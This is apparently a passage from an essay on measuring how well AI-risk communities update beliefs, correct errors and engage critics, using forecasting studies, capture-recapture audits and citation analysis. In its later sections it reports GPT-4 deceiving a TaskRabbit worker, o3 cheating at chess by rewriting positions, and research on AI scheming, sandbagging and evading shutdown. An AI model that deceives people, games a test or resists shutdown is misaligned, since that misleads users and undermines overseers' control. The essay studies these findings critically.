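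Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% on whether a legislature will pass an AI law this year, then moves to 90%, 10%, 90%, 10% and 90%, and the law passes. The squared changes are 0.16, 0.64 four times, and 0.01, which add up to 2.73. A Bayesian who starts at 50% would average a total of 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian's total would exceed 2.69 at most 5% of the time, so this one series is good evidence that the forecaster overreacts. They suspect the true cut-off is much lower, about 1.31.

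A series of estimates can also move less than expected even if the forecaster is perfectly rational. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that ten years will pass without a major AI accident, then raises the estimate by ten percentage points after every two years without one. The squares of these five 0.1 changes add up to 0.05, a fifth of the expected 0.25. Each quiet period is slightly reassuring, but an accident would have sent the estimate straight to zero. Across all possible outcomes, those large falls would bring the average up to 0.25.

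Too little movement in a single series therefore proves nothing. The researcher would need many series. For 200 independent series starting at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a Bayesian's total movement should fall between 14.6 and 85.4 with at least 95% probability. If all 200 looked like the accident forecasts, the total would be 10, which is too low. With 20 series, there is no lower limit. Overreaction in a community is therefore easier to detect than stubbornness, although stubbornness is the more common accusation in the AI debate.

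Extinction forecasts are harder still to test. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using the more powerful version of their test, which pools many forecasts, unless the total movement is at least 3. A sceptic who starts at 0.12% should average about 0.0012 of movement per question, so reaching a total of 3 would take about 2,500 resolved questions of this kind.

Many people in this debate give the year in which they expect AGI and revise it often. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of revisions to an expected value could be normal for some flow of news. For the test to apply, people would have to state the probability that AGI will arrive by a fixed date, or say how uncertain they are about the year.

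The test also doesn't measure whether people's starting beliefs were correct. In simulations, it flagged Bayesians with a mistaken starting belief about as rarely as those with a correct one. A community could pass while being badly wrong about AI, provided it responded sensibly to new information.

When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers forecasting geopolitical events, beliefs moved about 20% more than they should have. People who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a stable habit. The test can also detect a fault that a calibration check misses. Someone who remembers only the latest piece of news can be well calibrated every day and still change their forecast back and forth without learning anything.

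A community can revise its beliefs by about the right amount overall while reacting too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found both errors in an experiment and in betting and financial markets (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2021). A forum might, for example, get excited about every minor product launch but barely respond to a major breakthrough.

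### How accurate forecasters revise

Atanasov and colleagues tested whether forecasters' revision habits are related to their accuracy. They studied 515 people in a four-year forecasting tournament with 481 questions, most of them on geopolitics. They measured each person's habits on half of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the other half. The average person made two forecasts per question and changed their estimate by 20 percentage points at a time. People who had already been named superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and changed their estimates by 11 points at a time.

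Forecasters who made small, frequent changes to their predictions were the most accurate. On the Brier scale used earlier, they scored about 0.15, compared with 0.22 for those who made large, infrequent changes. Forecasters who often re-entered their previous number were slightly less accurate than those who rarely did.

The people who made small changes had usually been closer to the truth from the start, so they had less to fix. Their accuracy does not mean that everyone should make smaller changes. When the researchers artificially shrank everyone's revisions, accuracy got worse, and 65% of participants would have scored better on their final forecasts with larger revisions. Frequent revisers were no more accurate than others at first but improved as the question went on.

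These results also seem to conflict with the 20% excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin found in data from the same tournament. But the forecasters may have both overreacted and underreacted, because someone can change a forecast too much in response to minor news and still stop short of the right answer. Two reasonable measures of updating can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same group.

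Past accuracy was a much better guide to future accuracy than either habit. In the researchers' model, it was nearly five times as strong a predictor as the frequency of revision. Revision habits are therefore most useful where no good track record exists, as with most AI-risk communities.

Atanasov and colleagues suggest that the same signs could help people judge whole fields of inquiry. They think frequent, small changes of opinion may be a sign of a healthy field. Some schools of traditional medicine have not changed their dietary advice for centuries, which suggests that they ignore new evidence. In modern nutritional science, views on fat and sugar have swung widely, which suggests that the evidence is weak.

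The idea is plausible, but their data are about individuals, and half of the questions lasted less than three months. They also warn that the pattern may not hold where news arrives in a few large jumps, as in drug trials. AI news often arrives this way. When OpenAI's o3 raised the reported FrontierMath record from about 2% of the problems to about 25%, a forecaster who moved by only a percentage point or two would have made a mistake.

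Small revisions are also easy to fake. A community that knew outsiders were counting its revisions could change every estimate by one percentage point each week. Over a year this would add only about 0.005 to the movement total, too little for the Augenblick–Rabin test to detect.

### How far people have moved on AI risk

The XPT gave participants unusually good reasons to change their minds. They discussed their forecasts for four months and could earn money by persuading others. Yet *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, even the most active participants rarely changed their minds.

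Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, especially when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. The researchers point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

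Participants who commented on the institute's announcement also blamed the format. Discussion took place in comment threads, often between anonymous usernames. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time the details were hard to remember. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. One commenter reported that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

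The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a more intensive format for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply and had them work together for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with background reading, online discussion and video calls. The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The table gives their median estimates.

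| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine superforecasters, two domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force in the world | 2450 | 2045 |

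The gap between the two groups' estimates shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and nearly all of the change came from the concerned group. How much more open-minded that group looks depends on the scale. Its odds fell by 25%, from 1:3 to 1:4, while the sceptics' odds rose by 20%. A measure based on percentage points will nearly always make people with very low estimates look stubborn.

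The arguments may have had even less effect than these figures indicate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change not to their opponents' arguments but to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

The institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so poor listening doesn't seem to explain the lack of agreement. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview by 80,000 Hours, Karger said there was no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not. The groups started with different views of the world. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that less intelligent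 species had often gone extinct because humans arrived.

Participants also looked for early indicators, which the institute calls cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weak cruxes, although people often argue about them.

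This question also shows why standing still can be rational. Karger said the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. Bayes' rule then fixes what they should do if it doesn't happen:

(0.1% − 0.01 × 1%) / 0.99 ≈ 0.09%

A sceptic who moves from 0.1% to 0.09% by 2030 would look immovable but would have responded exactly as promised. Similarly, people shouldn't change their minds when someone repeats an argument they have heard many times, and many of the XPT's experts had thought about these risks for years.

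This defence has a limit. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfectly rational people cannot keep disagreeing if they started with the same beliefs and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows it, and so on. If both groups in the collaboration were rational, they must have started with different beliefs or not fully trusted each other's reasoning. Neither possibility shows who was right, but the second should worry both groups, since each had spent weeks studying the other.

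The best way to tell stubbornness from justified confidence is to have people say in advance what would change their minds, and by how much. The 22 participants did this. Most of their questions resolve by 2030, when researchers can check whether each person's views changed by the amount they had said they would. That check would provide stronger evidence of good updating than a count of changed minds.

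A count could also mislead because people influence one another. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their views on AI risk. The institute thinks the most likely reason is that people would treat such a change as a sign of important new evidence. Even so, if 50 forum members copy one colleague, their changes of view amount to a single update, like those of the followers in Goldman's example.

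LEAP provides a different kind of evidence, because its organisers repeated a question after nine months. Panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. In its June 2026 report on the eighth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that, among people who completed both rounds, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

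The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. Nine months of AI news seem to have done more to bring these two groups together than four months of paid persuasion did in the XPT, although the questions were very different, and extinction by 2100 is much further from anything participants could observe.

The averages hide a lot of disagreement about what the news meant. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Some of these changes may be noise, since people may not remember an answer they gave nine months earlier.

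Raising the forecasts was sensible, because AI had progressed faster than most of the panel expected. But a Bayesian's next revision should be zero on average. If the panel keeps raising its forecasts in every round, that will suggest its members are reacting too slowly, but the two rounds so far are too few to tell.

### The errors nobody found

A community's correction rate is the share of its errors that it publicly acknowledges and repairs. Corrections are fairly easy to count, but the number of errors is usually unknown. Suppose two communities each publish 12 corrections in a year. If one made 15 errors and the other made 60, their correction rates are 80% and 20%. Someone who saw only the corrections could not tell the two communities apart, or might assume that 12 corrections were a sign of careless work.

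Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, can also estimate how many errors a set of publications contains. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. To estimate errors, two reviewers check the same publications without consulting each other. If the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and ten appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30.

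The second reviewer found ten of the first reviewer's 20 errors, which suggests that this reviewer catches about half of all errors. If 15 is half, the total is about 30:

(20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the reviewers found 25 different errors, so about five remain that neither noticed. If the community corrected 12 of the 30, its correction rate is 40%.

That figure is approximate because the numbers are so small. A standard 95% range for the total number of errors runs up to about 36, and the total can't be lower than the 25 already found. The correction rate could therefore be anywhere from 33% to 48%. One such audit could distinguish two communities only if their correction rates differed a lot.

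The method also assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose eight errors are so obvious that both reviewers are certain to spot them. Without those eight, the reviewers found 12 and 7 errors, with two in common. The estimate for the less obvious errors is then (12 × 7) / 2, or 42. Adding back the eight gives a total of 50, two-thirds higher than the earlier estimate from the same lists, and lowers the correction rate to 24%. Reviewers from within a community are especially likely to notice and miss the same mistakes, which would make its correction rate look too high.

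Auditors would also have to agree on what counts as an error. A wrong unit or a broken formula is easy to classify, but it is much harder to decide whether a safety paper was wrong to ignore labour conditions, or an ethics paper to ignore the possibility of more capable AI. Restricting the audit to factual and mathematical errors would make it fairer but would leave out many of the mistakes each community thinks the other makes.

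Even an accurate correction rate doesn't show how quickly or visibly a community corrects its errors. An auditor could record the number of days between a credible report of an error and its correction, and whether the correction appears on the same page as the original claim. If 100,000 people saw an error and only 2,000 see the correction, the error is not fully corrected. The auditor should also give more weight to errors that changed a publication's conclusion, because otherwise a community could improve its rate by fixing misspelt names.

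### Two corrections in detail

The *AI 2027* scenario relied partly on a simulation of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One version of the simulation that titotal criticized assumed that each doubling in the length of task AI could complete took 10% less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes five months, all the later ones together take a limited time:

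5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5 / 0.1 = 50 months

titotal objected that the forecast depended very little on how capable AI was at the start, because the task length becomes infinite after 50 months whether AI started with tasks lasting an hour or a second. titotal also pointed out that a graph the forecasters had circulated did not come from the model it was supposed to illustrate.

In a public reply, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that titotal had found a few mistakes and some unclear explanations, said they would fix most of them, and offered a $500 bounty. They rejected titotal's larger conclusion and still considered superhuman programming by 2027 a serious possibility. They first said the criticism would not change their median date much, but Lifland later added that it might.

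They later replaced the simulation with the AI Futures Model, which initially gave later dates. In the summer of 2026, the team reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its timelines had become slightly shorter again, and that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident. It plans to publish regular updates. These revisions went in both directions, as one would hope from people following the evidence. But they mostly concern dates, so the belief-movement test can't show whether they were the right size.

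The team acknowledged and repaired its errors well, but it is less clear how many people noticed the corrections. 80,000 Hours had made a dramatised video of the scenario for a mass audience, while much of the argument about the model took place in forum posts and comments. Critics in effective altruism also argue that a bad quantitative model can be worse than none, because the numbers make it look rigorous. Defenders reply that rough numbers are better than none if people state the limits clearly. A correction rate can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether publishing the model was an error.

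The other case is the LEAP question whose answers the Forecasting Research Institute first misreported. The institute originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario. A footnote described the answers as the probability that the panel would choose "rapid", but the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose it.

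titotal gives an example of why the difference matters. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. They also think the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if progress is slower. Their probability that the panel will choose "rapid" should then be

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%

Someone who read this as their forecast of AI progress would overstate it by more than half. Asking for a percentage of panellists complicates this further, because the answer averages over very different possible futures.

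Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the EA Forum, had noticed the problem first. Bouchard doubts that AI will progress even as fast as the survey's slowest scenario, and so had reason to read the question closely. The institute quickly accepted one criticism, that it had left out the words "best matching". Bouchard made little progress on the larger problem and asked titotal to take over. After some discussion, the institute corrected three passages in the report and revised its announcement of the panel. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

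The institute defended the question itself, arguing that anyone can check in 2030 how the panel votes, whereas a forecast of "rapid progress" can't be scored objectively. Karger added that this error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which had several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the criticism did not undermine the whole report, but pointed out that the question was one of only a few about AI progress in general.

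Correcting the report's description could not fix the data already collected. At least one panellist, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others did. Bouchard also argued that the slowest scenario was so optimistic that it could have influenced people's answers, a problem that rewording the report can't fix. An auditor would have to decide whether to count this as a full or partial correction.

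Critics could find these errors because the authors had published their code in one case and the full text of the question in the other. This openness increases the number of known errors. Critics will find fewer errors in a community that keeps its methods private or makes only vague claims. If correction rates count only known errors, such a community could look better than a more open one that makes fewer mistakes.

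### Corrections in AI ethics and academic machine learning

In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported in *Large Image Datasets* that Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million pictures widely used in academic machine learning, contained racist and misogynistic labels. Its creators apologised, withdrew the collection and asked other researchers to delete their copies. This was a fast and thorough response to the report, but researchers had been using the data for more than a decade. An auditor's judgment of how quickly the error was corrected therefore depends on whether they measure from the report or from the original error.

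An error about energy use shows how hard it can be to decide which community is responsible. In 2019 Emma Strubell and colleagues, who study language processing, estimated that an automated search for a better language model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), one of the best-known papers in AI ethics, repeated the figure. Soon afterwards, David Patterson and colleagues at Google calculated that the real figure was about 3.2 tonnes, nearly 90 times lower. They had information about the search that outsiders lacked, but Google also had an interest in making AI look cleaner.

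An audit could count this as an error by the researchers who made the estimate, by the ethics scholars who repeated it, or by both. It could also credit the correction to machine-learning researchers as a group or treat it as a company defending itself. Each choice would change the communities' scores.

These cases show that safety researchers, forecasters and machine-learning academics have all made public corrections, and that ethics scholars have helped prompt them. The cases are poor evidence of which community corrects itself most often, because people remember unusual corrections and rarely hear about errors that nobody fixed. No known study has compared correction rates between these communities. Such a study would need a random sample of each community's publications, reviewers from inside and outside that community, and a definition of error that all the communities accepted before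 the reviewers began.

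## The case for judging communities by scholarly practice

A community can correct every error its members notice and still be wrong about something they all take for granted. People who don't share the assumption are more likely to spot it. Defenders of scholarly practice therefore argue that a community is reliable when outsiders can check its work, object to it in public and get an answer.

The argument goes back at least to John Stuart Mill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), Mill thought human judgement is so fallible that people need free criticism to justify even their true beliefs. *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, by the philosopher Helen Longino, explains why the critics should have different points of view. Data support a theory only given certain background assumptions. A correlation, for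 instance, is evidence of a cause only to someone who assumes something about how such causes work. If everyone in a community shares an assumption, nobody is likely to question it.

AI research has assumptions of this kind. Many models write out a "chain of thought" while working towards an answer, and safety researchers search these texts for signs of deception. A sentence about misleading the user is evidence of a hidden aim only if the text reflects what drives the model's behaviour. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute, point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that researchers dispute whether it does.

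### Longino's four conditions

Longino lists four conditions that a community must meet before its agreement counts as knowledge. An observer could tally something for each condition, though she did not write them as a scoring system.

| Condition | What it requires | What an observer could count |
|---|---|---|
| Venues for criticism | Recognised public places to challenge evidence, methods and assumptions | Share of publications that outsiders can answer where readers will see the answer |
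| Uptake of criticism | Beliefs that change over time in response to criticism | Share of sound outside criticisms that get a reply within six months, and share that change later work |
| Shared standards | Public standards that critics can appeal to | How often two reviewers, working separately, agree on whether a paper meets them |
| Tempered equality of authority | Agreement that does not come from power, money or shutting out dissent | Difference in ratings when the same criticism carries an insider's name and an outsider's |

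The first count is the easiest. The second requires someone to decide which criticisms were sound, because a community that accepted every objection would be no more reliable than one that ignored them all. The third can also mislead. Reviewers often disagree about the same paper, but the philosopher of science Carole Lee suggests that they may share the same standards and weigh them differently.

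Under Longino's "tempered" equality, how much say people have on a subject can depend on their training and past record, and a critic who refuses to answer objections can lose standing. The Alignment Forum shows how hard it is to tell a sensible quality filter from one that shuts out critics. According to Transformer, authors must first gain "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in AI alignment is not enough. The rule probably keeps out a lot of poor work, but it also lets insiders decide which critics can join. Swapping the names on a set of criticisms would show whether members take the same point less seriously when they think it comes from an outsider.

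Longino also says that communities have to answer only criticism that bears on their goals. A safety researcher could use this to dismiss questions about data labellers' wages, and an ethics scholar could use it to dismiss questions about AI systems that resist shutdown. Lari (2024), in *What counts as relevant criticism?*, finds a tension within Longino's account and examines it using feminist criticism of mainstream economics. When scoring communities, it might be fairest to count a criticism as relevant only if it challenges a claim the community has published.

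### What citations can show

Researchers usually measure insularity using citations. The simplest measure is the share of citations that go outside the group, but this means little unless it is compared with the share expected by chance.

Suppose researchers collect 1,000 papers on AI risk, 300 by community A and 700 by community B. If authors chose which papers to cite at random, 70% of A's citations would go to B and 30% of B's would go to A. Suppose the actual figures are 25% and 20%. A is then more insular after adjusting for community size, even though B sends a slightly smaller share of its citations outside.

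A: 25% / 70% = 0.36

B: 20% / 30% = 0.67

A ratio of 1 means no preference for one's own group, so A is more insular than B. B has a lower outside share only because fewer outside papers exist for it to cite.

The result also depends on which papers go into the pool. If only 100 of B's 700 papers are about the subject A studies, the pool of relevant papers is 400, of which 25% are B's, and A's ratio becomes exactly 1. An analyst could make A look closed or open just by choosing the pool, so a fair study would report both figures.

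The meaning of a citation is ambiguous, since it can express agreement, contempt or politeness. This is one reason *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science PhD students of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, used co-authorship instead of citation counts. The students also found no convincing way to adjust citation counts for a paper's age in such a fast-moving field.

A second measure is whether the cited source supports the claim. The best-known failure in AI safety concerns GPT-4, which reportedly tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps out bots, and pretended to be blind. As Summerfield and colleagues explain, people who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and, because the model could not use the web, did the browsing for it. The prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether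 the researcher also encouraged the lie.

An auditor could draw 200 citations at random from each community and read every source. If 30 of one community's citations did not support the claims attached to them, its estimated failure rate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 20%. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to reliably distinguish a community at 15% from one at 20%.

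This check tests whether authors report their sources faithfully, not whether the sources are right. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* would have passed the check for its disputed carbon estimate, because the paper it cited gave that figure. Auditors also have to read past the abstract. In the abstract of the survey described earlier, Field writes that only 21% of AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence. According to the results section, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, which is a much weaker finding.

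The third measure is whether authors cite their strongest opponents. A community could have a high outside-citation ratio but mention only critics who are easy to refute. To detect this, the opponents could nominate their ten best papers on a disputed claim, and the auditor could count how many papers defending the claim discuss at least one of them.

Field's survey gives an indirect idea of how AI experts would do on such a test, because people can't answer arguments they have never met. A third of respondents had never heard of the AI alignment problem or knew only the name. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and 77% for "coherent extrapolated volition" (the idea that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed). Part of this unfamiliarity is ordinary specialisation, since 41%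 also knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a standard tool in their own subject, and 43% about empirical risk minimisation.

The evidence is weak for Field's suggestion that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. Respondents' familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read about safety. When Field had respondents read a short passage about AI, including arguments for taking the danger seriously, their opinions hardly changed.

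### How far apart the communities are

The largest study of the divide between safety and ethics measures who writes papers with whom. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics, held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms and had a language model remove irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of co-author ties stayed within one community.

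Chance alone would keep many ties inside a community. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of the ties involving a safety author were with another safety author, and that the figure for ethics was 68.2%. Together these percentages imply that, of every 1,000 ties, about 469 joined two safety authors, 362 joined two ethics authors and 169 crossed the divide. Safety authors were therefore at 55% of the ends of ties and ethics authors at 45%. If people had chosen their co-authors at random, the share of ties crossing the divide would have been

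2 × 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 49%

The actual share was 17%, about a third of that. The separation is large, and Roytburg and Miller also found in their own tests that it was far greater than chance would produce.

Their other headline result is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the communities, but the figures in the underlying table are for authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between a safety author and an ethics author. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the paths, because a few very well-connected people would connect almost any two groups in this network. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other through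 five or fewer co-author ties, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

Co-authorship is also a poor guide to who reads whom, because rivals can study one another's work closely and never write a paper together. About half of the authors in the network had published work matching terms from both lists, so the boundary is less clear than the word "divide" implies. The study leaves out preprints and blog posts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also excluded blog posts, and *What holds AI safety together?* covers only papers. None of these studies measures how often forum posts cite outside work or outsiders cite forum posts.

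Within AI safety, the PhD students found more openness. More than 95% of the 1,815 authors belonged to a single connected network. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers of any institutions but worked with outsiders less than universities did. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation, yet they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who did most to connect the others. The students chose the papers by hand to represent what safety researchers regard as their canon. This selection probably favours well-connected authors.

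### Whether anyone checks the work

Outsiders may never check a community's claims, even if they can. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for signs of checking in ten alignment papers.

| What the paper contains | Papers out of ten | 95% range for all such papers |
|---|---|---|
| A discussion of limitations or remaining risk | 9 | 60–98% |
| Worst-case or adversarial tests | 4 | 17–69% |
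| Adequate disclosure of materials | 1 | 2–40% |
| Complete reporting of results | 1 | 2–40% |
| Independent verification of the main claim | 0 | 0–28% |

Independent verification could be a replication, an outside audit or an attempt by an external team to break the result. If a quarter of all alignment papers cited such a check, there would be only about a 6% chance that none of ten randomly drawn papers did. The practice is therefore probably uncommon, provided these ten papers are typical.

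Navaie coded all ten alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. Navaie describes the results as indicative only, and a double-coded study of at least 30 papers is under way. The verification test is also very hard for a new paper to pass, because other teams usually replicate a result after it is published. A better test would be to count, two years later, the papers that someone had tried to replicate.

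Navaie did not examine ethics papers or ordinary machine-learning papers in the same way, so zero out of ten might be normal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by John Ioannidis and colleagues showing that scientists in general rarely attempt replications, and that results often stay in circulation after later studies contradict them. The pilot shows a weakness in alignment research but gives no reason to rank it below neighbouring fields.

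In work presented at Princeton CITP, a technology-policy research centre, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community's culture through its forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. According to Navaie's summary, they found that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that its close ties and shared jargon bring it influence but could also leave it with only one way of thinking.

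An ethnography can show how people decide whom to believe, which citation counts can't. But Ahmed and colleagues described only one community, so their work can't show whether other communities rely on trust any less. Every large science relies on trust to some extent. The philosopher John Hardwig pointed out that in a big physics experiment no single member understands all the evidence, and each has to accept the others' results.

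Summerfield and colleagues make the most detailed criticism of the safety community's methods. They compare research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers, who had raised her like a child, collected such moments without checking how often they would occur by chance.

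The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and analysed the results. He found that trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of requests for an orange. Funders withdrew from the field after Terrace published.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in scheming research. A small set of overlapping authors, most of whom already expected very powerful AI soon, wrote most of the papers. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell in mid-2025, none of the main studies they reviewed had been through formal peer review. Some lacked a useful comparison. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly and it did, which may show only that models follow instructions.

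The critics see strengths as well as faults in the research. In a study of AI systems playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games, and the critics accept that it often cheated. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and these might just have been bad moves. The critics also praise the field for releasing code and data, and say they want better evidence and do not mean to dismiss the danger.

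The comparison rests on selected examples, and Summerfield and colleagues don't count how many papers have each fault. They also note that research on AI's social harms can suffer from selective reporting. The history they recount complicates the case for outsiders, because Terrace was an enthusiastic insider who had hoped that Nim would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. He needed only complete records and a willingness to count to overturn the field's main claim.

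### Does insularity make a community less accurate?

Counting outside citations is useful only if insular communities are less accurate than open ones. A result in philosophy suggests that isolation can help. Kevin Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated scientists who learn from their own experiments and from those of the colleagues they are in touch with. When the scientists formed a circle and each heard only from two neighbours, they were more likely to settle on the truth than when everyone heard from everyone else, but they took longer.

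Suppose a new treatment works for 60% of patients and the old one for 50%. A laboratory tries the new treatment on ten patients and abandons it if four or fewer recover, which will happen about 17% of the time. If every other laboratory hears the result at once and gives up too, the community has a 17% chance of losing the better treatment. If three laboratories run the test without hearing from one another, the chance that all three give up is 0.17³, or about 0.5%.

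However, isolation helps bad ideas survive longer as well as good ones. If the new treatment works for only 40% of patients, one laboratory has a 37% chance of continuing to use it after the test. With three isolated laboratories, the chance that at least one continues rises to 75%.

Zollman thinks something like this happened with stomach ulcers. News of the theory that acid caused them spread quickly, and researchers dropped the correct idea, that bacteria were responsible, before anyone had tested it properly.

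Later work showed that the effect is fragile. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015) reran the models with different settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* With more scientists, or a bigger difference between the two options, a fully connected community almost never settled on the wrong answer, so reducing contact could help very little. In the preprint, they call reducing contact "a robustly poor recommendation" for real communities. In *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*, Zollman (2012) also found that more contact between people who disagree often helps them reach the truth.

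Some questions about AI risk might meet the narrow conditions, because few teams study them and the evidence is hard to interpret. Even then, the result would not justify the safety community as its critics describe it, with researchers who hear a great deal from one another and less from outsiders. Zollman's circle does well because its members hear little from one another. In the community critics describe, a misleading finding could spread quickly and meet little resistance from outside.

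The result gives more support to keeping several communities apart. If safety researchers, ethics scholars and machine-learning academics all read the same papers and sought the same grants, one early mistake could mislead them all. For example, the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". A community that needed their approval might have given up on alignment, which is now a popular subject in computer science departments. Separation kept the idea alive, although its current popularity doesn't make it correct.

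There is also some evidence of harm. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, ignore established venues and reinvent existing methods. This wastes effort but doesn't necessarily make anyone's beliefs false.

A direct test would measure openness and accuracy in the same papers. Navaie proposes matching papers that follow good practices with similar papers that don't, then comparing how often their results replicate and how often their authors correct errors. To test insularity the same way, researchers would compare similar papers with different outside-citation ratios. They would need to compare papers within each community as well as between communities, because safety and ethics papers make different kinds of claims, some much easier to replicate than others.

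### Forums and conferences

Disputes about scholarly practice often turn into disputes about peer review, because the safety community argues so much on forums. Forum discussion is much faster than conference review, and anyone can read the objections and replies. Transformer criticizes the community's insularity, but describes discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as detailed and good-natured in a way that traditional venues rarely match.

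The response to *What holds AI safety together?* is a good example. The PhD students who wrote it posted their early results and asked readers to check the list of papers for mistakes. One reader replied that 200 papers was too few, since a single training programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers. The reader added that such programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, which might explain why universities looked so central. Another pointed out that the students had selected papers that certain parts of the community already treated as important. The students agreed to check their coverage and planned to compare their results with those from a larger collection. Conference reviewers might have raised the same points, but months later and to a much smaller audience.

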